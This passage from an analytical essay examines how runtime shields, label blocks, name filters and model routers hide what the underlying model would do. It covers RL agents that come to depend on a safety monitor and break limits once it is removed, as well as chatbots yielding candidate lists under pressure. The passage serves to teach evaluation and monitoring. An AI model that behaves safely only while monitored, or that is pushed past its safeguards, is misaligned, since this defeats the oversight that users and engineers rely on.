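Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone steady while random disturbances pushed it. They used five versions of common learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. No shielded agent violated the safety requirement. On the drone task, three of the unshielded versions had violation rates of 94% to 96% even after training, although another had no violations.

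The next table shows how often the shield intervened after the drone agents finished training. PPO is on-policy, while SAC and TD3 are off-policy. The discrete version of PPO chooses from a list of actions, and the others choose from a continuous range. The backup controller is a conventional program that keeps the drone safe.

| Algorithm | Random safe action | Backup controller | Backup controller, with penalty | Nearest safe action | Nearest safe action, with penalty |
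|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete | 2% | 41% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
| PPO, continuous | 23% | 27% | 8% | 47% | 44% |
| SAC | 5% | 17% | 4% | 52% | 49% |
| TD3 | 12% | 5% | 5% | 26% | 26% |

The penalty worked well with the backup controller for every algorithm except TD3, whose rate was already low. With projection, the penalty made a large difference only for discrete PPO. The table omits masking because Krasowski and colleagues instead measured how much choice the mask left the agent.

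For discrete PPO and SAC, the shield intervened much less often when it substituted a random safe action than when it used the backup controller. The indifference argument could explain this. A random safe action is usually worse than the best one, so the learner tends to get less reward when it proposes an unsafe action. A good backup controller removes that disadvantage. TD3 shows the opposite pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation.

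As expected, recording the executed action caused problems for PPO, the on-policy algorithm. With random replacement, the intervention rate rose from 23% to 86% for continuous PPO and from 2% to 82% for discrete PPO, but fell from 12% to 7% for TD3.

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement earned higher rewards on average than projection or masking, and they recommend adding a penalty where possible. But they tested the shielded agents with the shield on, so the intervention rates suggest how much the agents relied on it but not how they would have performed without it.

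### Taking the shield away

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts … Reinforcement Learning Agents*. "Run time assurance" is their term for a monitor that corrects unsafe actions after the learner has chosen them. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested the finished agents with and without the monitor.

The main task was to dock a simulated spacecraft. The craft started 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to come within 20 meters at no more than 0.2 meters per second. The safety requirement was a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. At 100 meters, the limit was about 0.4 meters per second.

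The monitors differed in how they intervened and how they judged safety. Some handed control to a backup controller only at the last moment, while others made the smallest correction that kept the craft safe. Some checked the craft's state against a safe region that engineers had defined in advance, while others simulated whether the backup controller could still keep the craft safe. The table covers docking in two dimensions with PPO, and its last two columns give the number of steps per docking attempt.

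| Monitor | Training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Interventions, monitor on | Violations, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, simulated check | With monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Backup controller, simulated check | With monitor and penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Backup controller, predefined region | With monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
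| Backup controller, predefined region | With monitor and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Smallest correction, predefined region | With monitor and penalty | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |
| Smallest correction, predefined region | Without monitor, penalty for violations | 68% | 69% | 135 | 1.2 |

The agents in the first row depended heavily on the monitor. They seem to have learned to approach fast and rely on it to brake. With the monitor on, they finished in 483 steps on average, compared with 709 for agents trained without one. With the monitor off, they broke the speed limit in an average of 148 out of 176 steps.

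The third row shows that the success rate alone is not enough to detect dependence on the monitor. Without the monitor, the agents' docking success rate fell by only 2 percentage points, but they broke the speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps.

The last two rows show that intervention counts can also mislead, because the smallest-correction monitor corrects many actions that would not have broken the speed limit. It intervened often in both cases, 199 and 135 times per attempt. Without the monitor, however, the agents that had trained with it committed 153 violations, while those that had trained alone committed about one.

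Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor and that a penalty makes this less likely. The penalty did not always prevent dependence, as the second row shows, but in three-dimensional docking with the same monitor, penalized agents succeeded in 89% of attempts with the monitor and 92% without it. On the pendulum task, PPO agents that recorded the executed action kept the pendulum within bounds for all 200 steps with the monitor on, but for an average of only 65 with it off.

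Comparisons between set-ups are rough because results vary a lot by chance. Hamilton and colleagues trained a new group of ten unmonitored, penalized agents for each of the four monitors. These groups were all trained the same way, but their success rates in two-dimensional docking with no monitor present ranged from 68% to 93%. Testing the same agents with the monitor on and off avoids this problem.

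The study also finds that dependence is more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because the designers had chosen the rewards for PPO, and SAC rarely learned to dock with them.

The most reliable method overall was to train without a monitor and penalize violations. That is feasible only where violations do no harm, as in a simulation. Where violations do harm, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a monitor and penalizing each of its interventions.

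### Research in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers evaluate the policy and the shield as a single system. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) treats the shielded system's return as the relevant objective, because the environment receives only filtered actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a safety filter need not limit the performance an agent can eventually reach. This answers a common objection to shields, but the policy may still be unsafe without the filter, which keeps the agent within the safe set.

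*Learning When to Act* (2026) treats reliance on the shield as an advantage. Its controllers choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the shield and its penalty together shortened the average wait on a cart-and-pole task from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds and made control less accurate, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In another test, with a fixed waiting time, the shield intervened in 80.6% of steps on the pendulum task and so provided most of the control.

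Other researchers do not assume that engineers can supply a model of the environment in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from data and keeps updating it. To collect that data, the agent may have to try actions that the current shield forbids, so the method has to trade safety against exploration.

Two approaches could make a policy less dependent on its shield. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the policy becomes safe. Another option is to train without a shield and add one for deployment, as in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The policy then never learns to depend on the shield, but according to the paper, the shield's replacement actions may be safe without being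 good.

These papers focus more on the combined system's performance than on whether the policy would be safe without the shield. They don't overturn the finding that agents can become dependent on the shield.

### If the shield always stays on

If engineers never remove the shield and the proof's conditions hold, the corridor robot's dependence on the shield does no harm, because the robot never falls, whatever action it proposes.

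The policy matters when a condition fails. Suppose a mistake in the model of the corridor makes the shield miss 1% of the "left" proposals. Over 1,000 visits, robots that propose "left" 500 times fall about 5 times, while robots that propose it 10 times average about 0.1 falls. A policy that has learned to avoid danger therefore limits the harm when the shield fails. Training behind a shield can remove this protection without changing any result that engineers see while the shield works.

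### Reporting results with the shield on and off

An evaluation should report results with the shield on, as people will use the system, and with it off, to show what the policy has learned. It should also report the intervention rate. Both tests should count violations as well as rewards. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

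The test without the shield should be run in a simulation, where a fall does no damage. A simulation also avoids the selective labels problem, because evaluators can rerun the same situation and allow the action that the shield blocked. Without its shield, however, an agent soon reaches states that did not occur in training, and one early mistake may then lead to repeated failures. Reporting the time to the first violation, as well as the total number of violations, would help to separate the early mistake from the failures that follow it.

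Of the three figures, only the intervention rate can reveal dependence on the shield during real use, because engineers can measure it without removing the shield. But they can compare it only between agents behind the same shield, as the smallest-correction monitor showed.

Evaluators can also leave the shield on and replace the learner's proposals with random ones, much as the support desk could replace its model with a constant answer. In the corridor, a robot with random proposals gets past the stairwell every time, so a trained robot's perfect score there is no evidence that it has learned anything.

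## Consumer AI products: blocked labels, blocked names and switched models

People who use a photo app or a chatbot can't switch off its overrides to see how the model behaves without them, as engineers can with a robot's safety shield in a simulation. Companies also seldom explain which rules they apply, so most of the public evidence comes from product failures, journalists' tests and short company statements.

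### The labels that disappeared from Google Photos

Google Photos uses an image classifier to label people's pictures, so they can type "cat" to find pictures of their cat. In 2015, soon after the app's launch, the Black software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labeled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

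According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google then stopped applying the label "gorilla", and an executive promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces and on which words to use for photos of people. Google also said its training data had contained too few photos of Black people. At this stage, the block was meant to patch a known model error until a better model was ready.

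In 2018 *Wired* searched a library of animal photos in Google Photos and got no results for "gorilla" or "monkey". Google then confirmed that it had removed some terms for monkeys and apes, according to Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier*. In 2023 *The New York Times* ran a similar test with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates.

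This test was informative because the searches for cats and kangaroos showed that the app could recognize animals in general. In a similar comparison, Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*, so its failure to find a gorilla did not suggest a special rule. Apple's app found most animals but not most primates. It returned results for "gorilla" when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple apparently accepted the search term and withheld only the visual label, though the company declined to comment.

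### What a blocked label hides

In an invented example, a photo service holds a million pictures, 1,000 of which show gorillas. The table compares an old classifier with a much better one, before and after the company blocks the "gorilla" label.

| | Old classifier | Better classifier | Either classifier, label blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla photos labeled correctly | 900 | 990 | 0 |
| Share of gorilla photos found | 90% | 99% | 0% |
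| Photos of people labeled "gorilla" | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of "gorilla" labels that are right | 90% | 99.9% | No labels |

The block eliminates the false labels, but it also stops the app from finding any of the gorillas. The last column is the same for both classifiers, so outside testers cannot tell whether the company has fixed the original problem. The company could find out by running the classifier on test photos and keeping the labels that the app discards. Somebody would then have to look at the photos, because the number of discarded labels is nearly the same for the old classifier (1,000) and the better one (991).

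This only works if the classifier still produces the label. If Google's engineers removed "gorilla" from the classifier's vocabulary instead of filtering it out afterward, the classifier has no raw output for that label, and they would have to test a version that includes it.

Google has since given a different reason for the block. In 2023, a spokesperson said the benefit of labeling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm", PetaPixel reported. By this reasoning, the block is a safeguard against a rare and serious error rather than a patch. With the old classifier in the example, the block gives up 900 correct labels to prevent 100 false ones, so it is justified if a false label does more than 9 times as much harm as a correct label does good. With the better classifier, the ratio would have to exceed 990. A racist label may well be that harmful compared with the convenience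 of finding a gorilla photo. But Google needs the classifier's current error rate to make this comparison, and it can't get that rate from the app while the block is in place.

Google executive Yonatan Zunger said that the app had also labeled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). Blocking "dog" would have prevented those errors too, but it would have removed a more useful label, since far more people want to find pictures of their dog than of a gorilla.

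A block in one product may not apply to others from the same company. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Google Photos could not find gorillas in 2018, but Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, Google's image-recognition service for businesses, each identified one correctly. A test of Photos alone would have been a poor guide to Cloud Vision's output. If Cloud Vision used a similar classifier without the block, its customers could have received the false labels as well as the correct ones.

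Blocking a few labels also does not fix a classifier's other errors. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google service labeled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun.

In August 2026 a user reported that Google Photos returned nothing for "cannabis" and similar terms, although the user said the drug was legal where they lived. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that Google ran searches of people's own pictures through safety filters meant for requests to its Gemini chatbot. This would explain why the Gemini-powered search refused, but not why the older search, which doesn't use Gemini, failed too. If a filter rejects the search term, the results don't show how well the classifier recognizes the plant.

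### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When they typed the name or the chatbot began to write it, they saw the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and the chat ended. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reproduced the error with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

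OpenAI told *The Guardian*, in a statement quoted by ZME Science, that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer". It fixed the problem with that name within about a day, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that the other five names still caused the error. The Deccan Herald reported that a spokesperson would not discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

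A chatbot's model writes its reply piece by piece, and an error message cut these replies off mid-sentence, which suggested that a separate filter was at work. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid a name, the model would probably have written a polite refusal or left the name out of an otherwise normal reply. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, pointed to stronger evidence. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends text to the model and receives its replies. The filter was therefore part of the ChatGPT app, not the model.

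Asking ChatGPT about the filter was less useful. After the fix, The Independent asked why it had been unable to write the name, and it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" along with a possible filtering problem. A model cannot observe a filter that acts on its text after it is generated, so unless OpenAI supplies the information, the model can only give a plausible guess.

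### A rule without a stated reason

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why each name was on the list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had committed a crime that he had actually reported. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* says a reader of the site noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat, roughly a year and a half before the other names became news. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about asking OpenAI to delete his data under European privacy law. Jonathan Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented an accusation against him, but told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Nobody could find a complaint from Zittrain or Faber.

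Techdirt calls the explanations speculation. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, replied in a comment under the article that the filter was added in April 2023, after a settlement with Hood, to prevent false statements about people. The timing supports Edwards's account in Hood's case, but it does much less to explain why the filter includes Zittrain and Faber.

An outsider who doesn't know why a block was added can't tell whether it is still needed after several generations of models. If OpenAI blocked Hood's name to stop false statements about him, it should remove the block once newer models no longer make them, but a legal agreement or deletion request could still require the block.

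Whatever its purpose, the rule also blocked everyone who shared the name, because the filter looked only for a string of letters. Many people are called David Mayer, and users spent days arguing over which one OpenAI had meant. Some suspected an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune, who told *The Guardian* that he had never asked for a block. A language model can often use the rest of the conversation to tell namesakes apart, but the rule ignored that context.

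Such interruptions can also distort a test of the model. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 factual questions about people through the app, and 20 of the questions trigger the filter. Without the filter, the model would answer 900 correctly, including 10 of those 20.

| How the evaluator scores the 20 interrupted answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model without the filter | 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% |
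| Counts them as wrong | 890 of 1,000 | 89.0% |
| Leaves them out | 890 of 980 | 90.8% |

Counting the interruptions as wrong measures the app fairly but slightly understates the model's performance. Leaving them out overstates it, because the model handles the blocked names badly. The error message lets an evaluator find the 20 answers to investigate, but an empty search result in Google Photos looks the same as an ordinary failure to recognize an animal.

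### Sending sensitive messages to another model

A company can also change which model answers. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

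By the end of the month the company was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT chose the model separately for each message and switched only temporarily. He said the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder noted that this was broader than the acute distress in the original announcement.

Many paying users objected, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Some had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose style they liked. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one of them wrote that the screen still showed "GPT-4o" after the system had switched to GPT-5. The user would accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was answering.

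OpenAI first answered that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. Later, some replies carried a note with the words "Used GPT-5" and a short explanation. Another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes this note. Such a label is much better for users and for anyone who studies the replies afterward. Someone in distress might take it as a rebuke, but a small note under a helpful reply seems unlikely to do much harm.

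In an October document, OpenAI (2025) said that sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected GPT-5's automatic setting or a non-reasoning model, so that people received help more quickly. Many of the messages that the September design would have escalated now went to a fast model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose.

### Replacing an answer and replacing the model

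The name filter acted on a reply that the model had already begun to write. Someone with access to the system could save that text and judge whether the filter was right to stop it. When the router sends a message to another model, the model the user selected writes nothing, so, as with email from blacklisted senders, there is no raw output unless somebody runs the model separately.

Replacing the model also makes the final output harder to predict than showing a fixed error message, because the second model can make its own mistakes. The router is also a model, and it can misclassify a message based on the conversation, even if the rule "send sensitive messages to model B" is fixed.

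An invented example shows how routing can mislead an evaluator. Users who have selected model A send 500 sensitive messages. Model A would give a poor reply to 30% of them and model B to 10%. The router detects 400 and sends them to B, and the messages it misses are no harder than the rest. The company can improve either model A or the router.

| | At first | After improving model A | After improving the router |
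|---|---|---|---|
| Poor replies if A answered every message | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
| Messages sent to B | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| Poor replies from B | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Poor replies from A | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Poor replies that users receive | 70 (14%) | 60 (12%) | 60 (12%) |

Before either improvement, an evaluator who tests the app with model A selected would attribute a 14% failure rate to a model that fails 30% of the time. Either improvement lowers the app's failure rate to 12%, so users of the app benefit equally. But a small company that had built a counseling service on model A through the API, without the router, would benefit only from the improvement to the model.

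In October 2025, OpenAI changed both ChatGPT's default model and its routing of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an October 3 update improved the default model and reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards on mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. That month, the company also began sending sensitive parts of conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. Comparing ChatGPT's replies before and after October would measure the combined effect of both changes. To measure the update alone, evaluators would have to give the same messages to the old and new versions of the model with routing off.

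ChatGPT's safety features can also change what the model reads. OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in a person's earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They help because a message can look harmless without the context of what the person wrote the day before. But with them, two people can send the same message to the same model and get different replies. A tester with a new account has no history to summarize and so would not see this safeguard.

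The dispute over GPT-4o ended in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. The company announced no changes to the API at the time, so developers could keep using GPT-4o, but later tests of ChatGPT would not cover it.

### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

The difference between a model and a product became a subject of public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the results, which NPR first reported.

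In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The errors in 5.9% of answers, about four in ten of the faulty ones, could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was faulty, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure is therefore not a good estimate for the products at the extremes.

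Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports both statements.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Anyone testing or building with a developer interface decides which instructions the model receives and whether it can search the web. Voting deadlines differ by state and change between elections, so a model that relies on its training data may give an old date that a web search would correct. If the testers had used the developer interface for Claude and the ordinary app for ChatGPT, part of the difference in results could have come from the set-up.

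The nonprofit's answer is good if the web test was large enough. Comparable error rates would mean that the developer interface doesn't explain Claude's poor result, since voters who used the website were getting wrong answers about as often. But comparable rates would not prove that the safeguards had no effect. On 300 questions, the web version might correct 30 of the developer interface's 100 errors and introduce 30 new ones, leaving the error rate at one in three. The testers could check this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and comparing the answers one by one.

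NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. It is hard to tell from such a test why the chatbots held back at first. A chatbot may decline because of its training, instructions that the company adds to each conversation, or a filter. Only the effects of training are sure to remain when another company builds on the model.

### Which one to test

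In an earlier election study, the organizers deliberately tested five models through their developer interfaces. In January 2024 they gathered about 50 experts, including election officials, to rate the models' answers. They explained in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but that chatbots and other AI services rely on them. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the country.

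The drop from about half in 2024 to 13.9% in 2026 probably reflects some real progress, but it doesn't show how much. The two studies asked different questions and judged the answers differently, and the first tested models while the second mostly concerned products.

The best argument for testing the product is that voters use it. If the app looks up the correct deadline, it hardly matters to them that the model would have given last year's date. Conversely, when a question about David Mayer ended in an error message, the model's ability to answer it didn't help the user, and a test of the model alone would have missed that failure.

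But a company that builds on the model may get none of the product's protections. Google's business customers could receive labels that Google Photos withheld, and OpenAI's name filter did not apply to developers. A developer who chooses a model because its chatbot did well in a test could be relying on a filter or router that does not come with the model. The chatbot's own users would also lose that protection if the company removed the filter or router, or if it failed.

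Product tests also go out of date quickly. OpenAI removed one name from its filter in a day and changed where it sent sensitive messages within weeks. Microsoft told NPR that it had already improved Copilot's election answers. A developer can often keep using a fixed version of a model for longer, so a test of that version stays useful while the app around it changes.

An evaluator should test both the app and the model through the developer interface whenever possible, using the same questions, and state for each result the date, the model version, and whether web search, filters and routing were on. If only one test is possible, the choice depends on who will use the result. Someone advising voters should test the app that voters use, with its ordinary settings. A company planning to build its own election guide should test the model through the developer interface, with the instructions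 and search tools that the guide will have.

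## What to log and what disagreement reveals

People who test a chatbot from outside have to infer its rules from its outputs, but the company that runs it can record what each rule did. Much of the evidence in the earlier cases exists because someone kept such records. For example, researchers could test federal probation officers' overrides because the files included both the original risk level and the adjusted one.

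### A record of one decision

The table shows a useful record for one message at the support desk in the earlier example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input reference | Message 4817, with a stored copy of the text the model received |
| Model version | Urgency model 2.1, which marks a message as urgent at 50% or more |
| Raw output | Not urgent, probability 22% |
| Rules that fired | Keyword rule, version 3 |
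| Final output | Urgent |
| Reason | The message contains "outage" |
| Review | March 3: a support agent who saw only the final output disagreed |
| Later outcome | Not urgent, because the customer was asking about last year's outage |

The stored copy matters because data can change after a decision, as some families' records did in Allegheny County. The record includes the 50% threshold because the desk could adjust it without changing the model.

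The outcome field should have separate values for cases where nothing bad happened and cases where nobody could have found out whether anything did, so that cases affected by selective labels do not count as successes.

The system should log every case, not only overrides. Otherwise the team can't calculate rates or look for errors where no rule fired. Full records take up space and may contain personal data, so the team might keep short records of all cases and full records of a random sample.

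### A recipe that keeps the model's verdict

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, sample code from the software company Temporal, lets fixed rules overrule a language model. The model classifies text from users as "safe", "review" or "block" and gives its reasoning. The rules then check for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and change the classification to "block" if they find any. In one example, a user praises a product and gives an email address for a special deal. The model classifies the text as promotional but safe, and a rule blocks it because of the address. The stored result includes the model's classification and reasoning as well as the rule's.

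This is much better than keeping only the final output, but the code has two gaps. When a rule overrides the model, the rule's confidence replaces the model's, so nobody can check the model's calibration on those cases. And if the model has already chosen "block", the code skips the rules, so it doesn't record how often a rule's condition holds.

At the support desk, code like this would record the 800 messages that the rule changed but not the 200 that the model and the rule both marked as urgent. The firing rate would appear to be 8% instead of 10%, and the model would appear to have missed every urgent message containing the keyword, although it had correctly marked 180 of them as urgent. A programmer could close both gaps by running the rules on every message and storing the model's confidence in a separate field.

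### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some record-keeping a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include some that affect product safety (Annex I) and some with sensitive uses, such as judging creditworthiness (Annex III). *Article 12* of the act requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

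The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

Neither article mentions raw outputs or hard-coded overrides, so a company could argue that its model and rules form a single system and log only what that system returns. But Article 14 gives the company a reason to log the model's raw output as well, because an overseer who doesn't know that a rule replaced the model's answer can hardly interpret the output correctly.

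*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The log should also include what people saw. In Allegheny County, a log of scores alone would be misleading for cases where staff saw only a protocol label.

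Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Other laws, such as those on data protection, can change this period. Six months is often too short to tell whether a decision was right. A bank may need 18 to 24 months to judge a borrower, and Allegheny's model predicts events up to two years ahead. The act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, which is a good reason to keep such logs longer.

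None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A European bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without having to produce these logs.

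### Two words with the same override rate

A single override rate for a whole system can hide large differences between its rules. At the support desk, the rule changed 800 messages and was right about 420 of them. If it had covered two words instead of one, with each accounting for half of the changes, those totals would not show how often it was right for each word.

| Word | Messages changed | Rule right | Model right |
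|---|---|---|---|
| "Outage" | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| "Refund" | 400 | 60 | 340 |
| Total | 800 | 420 | 380 |

The overall rate of 8% doesn't show that one word works well and the other badly. If the desk dropped "refund", it would miss 60 more urgent messages but avoid 340 false alarms, and its accuracy would rise from 93.4% to 96.2%. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups of cases, which is why US bank regulators separated high-side from low-side overrides.

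### Why the rate changed

The override rate can change because of a new model, new rules or different cases. To separate these causes, a team can run the old model and old rules on the new cases, then swap in the new model and new rules one at a time.

Suppose the desk's rule covers one keyword in the first month. In the second month, the desk installs a better model and adds another keyword, and the messages change too. The desk receives 10,000 messages each month.

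| Messages | Model | Rules | Messages on which a rule fires | Messages changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | Old | Old | 1,000 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Second month | Old | Old | 1,500 | 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Second month | New | Old | 1,500 | 700 | 7.0% |
| Second month | New | New | 1,800 | 850 | 8.5% |

The new messages raised the rate by 4 percentage points, the new model lowered it by 5, and the new keyword raised it by 1.5. The desk would have reported the net increase from 8.0% to 8.5%, which looks like ordinary variation.

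The size of each effect can depend on the order of the changes. If the desk had added the keyword but kept the old model, the rule would have changed 1,450 messages, or 14.5%. The keyword would then have added 2.5 points instead of 1.5, because the old model labels fewer of the extra messages as urgent. Reporting all four combinations of model and rule for the second month avoids an arbitrary choice of order.

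This method requires the old model, and a team that rents its model from another company may lose access to it. The team can prepare by running the old and new versions on the same messages before it switches. Even a complete set of reruns shows only why the rate changed. To tell whether the new model or keyword is an improvement, somebody has to find out which answers were right.

### Labeling the disagreements

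The support desk has only two possible answers, so either the rule or the model is right about each of the 800 changed messages. Labeling all 800 would show that the rule is right on 420 and the model on 380. That difference of 40 messages out of 10,000 is the rule's entire 0.4-point gain in accuracy, so staff can measure the gain without labeling the other 9,200.

Staff could label a random sample of the 800 instead. A sample of 100 gives the rule's share of correct answers to within about 10 percentage points. If the share in the sample is 52%, the true share is probably between 42% and 62%, and the rule could be doing anything from lowering accuracy by 1.3 points to raising it by 1.9. Staff would need to label more than 500 of the 800 messages to show that the true share, 52.5%, is above 50%. Ideally, they would label the messages without knowing which answer came from the rule.

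A small labeled sample is enough to judge a rule that is very good or very bad. Zhang (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?*, reports a very bad one, applied to simulated robots choosing between two actions under unfamiliar physical conditions. The rule imposed one action whenever all its sources favored it, however small the margin. It changed 234 of 1,440 decisions, correcting 46 errors but making 188 correct decisions wrong. The rule was right in only 20% of the cases it changed, so labeling 50 of them would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

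A breakdown by physical condition would have shown where the rule went wrong. Of the 188 decisions it spoiled, 172 involved backlash (slack in a mechanism), one of the three conditions in the test. The results come from a simulation and from data used in development, so they don't show how often such rules fail elsewhere.

Zhang also tested a narrower rule, whose condition held in 455 of 720 decisions. It changed only 28 of them, all correctly. But it depended on knowing whether each action had failed, so a real robot could not have applied it before acting.

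When there are more than two possible answers, the rule and the model can both be wrong. If Temporal's model chooses "safe" and a rule changes this to "block", the right answer may be "review". The person labeling a disagreement should therefore record the correct answer, not just whether the rule or the model did better.

Labels on the cases where two classifiers disagree are also not always enough to compare them. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines F1, which combines the share of urgent messages a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Because F1 depends on the total numbers of catches and misses, the cases on which the classifiers agree can affect which one scores higher.

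At the support desk, F1 rises from 0.59 for the raw output to 0.74 for the final output. Using a formula that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues derive, the 800 labels are enough to show that the final output has the higher F1, whatever the correct labels for the other messages are. Other comparisons can also need labels for items on which the outputs agree. In 3,200 comparisons of two models on batches of 500 items, they needed about 75 labels on average, about 55 of them for disagreements, to choose a model whose F1 was at most 0.01 below the other's.

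### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

With the rule in place, the support desk still makes 660 errors. Labeling every disagreement finds only 380 of them.

| Source of the error | Missed urgent messages | False alarms | Found by labeling disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule changed a correct answer | 0 | 380 | Yes |
| The rule and the model were both wrong | 0 | 20 | No |
| No rule applied | 80 | 180 | No |

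All 80 missed urgent messages are in the last row. The desk could label every disagreement and still find none of them, because its rule can only add alarms and so never disagrees with the model about a message that the system fails to mark.

A second rule or model that covered every message would help only to the extent that it made different errors from the first. Engineers once hoped to make programs err differently by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Some also proposed testing these versions by comparing their outputs and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

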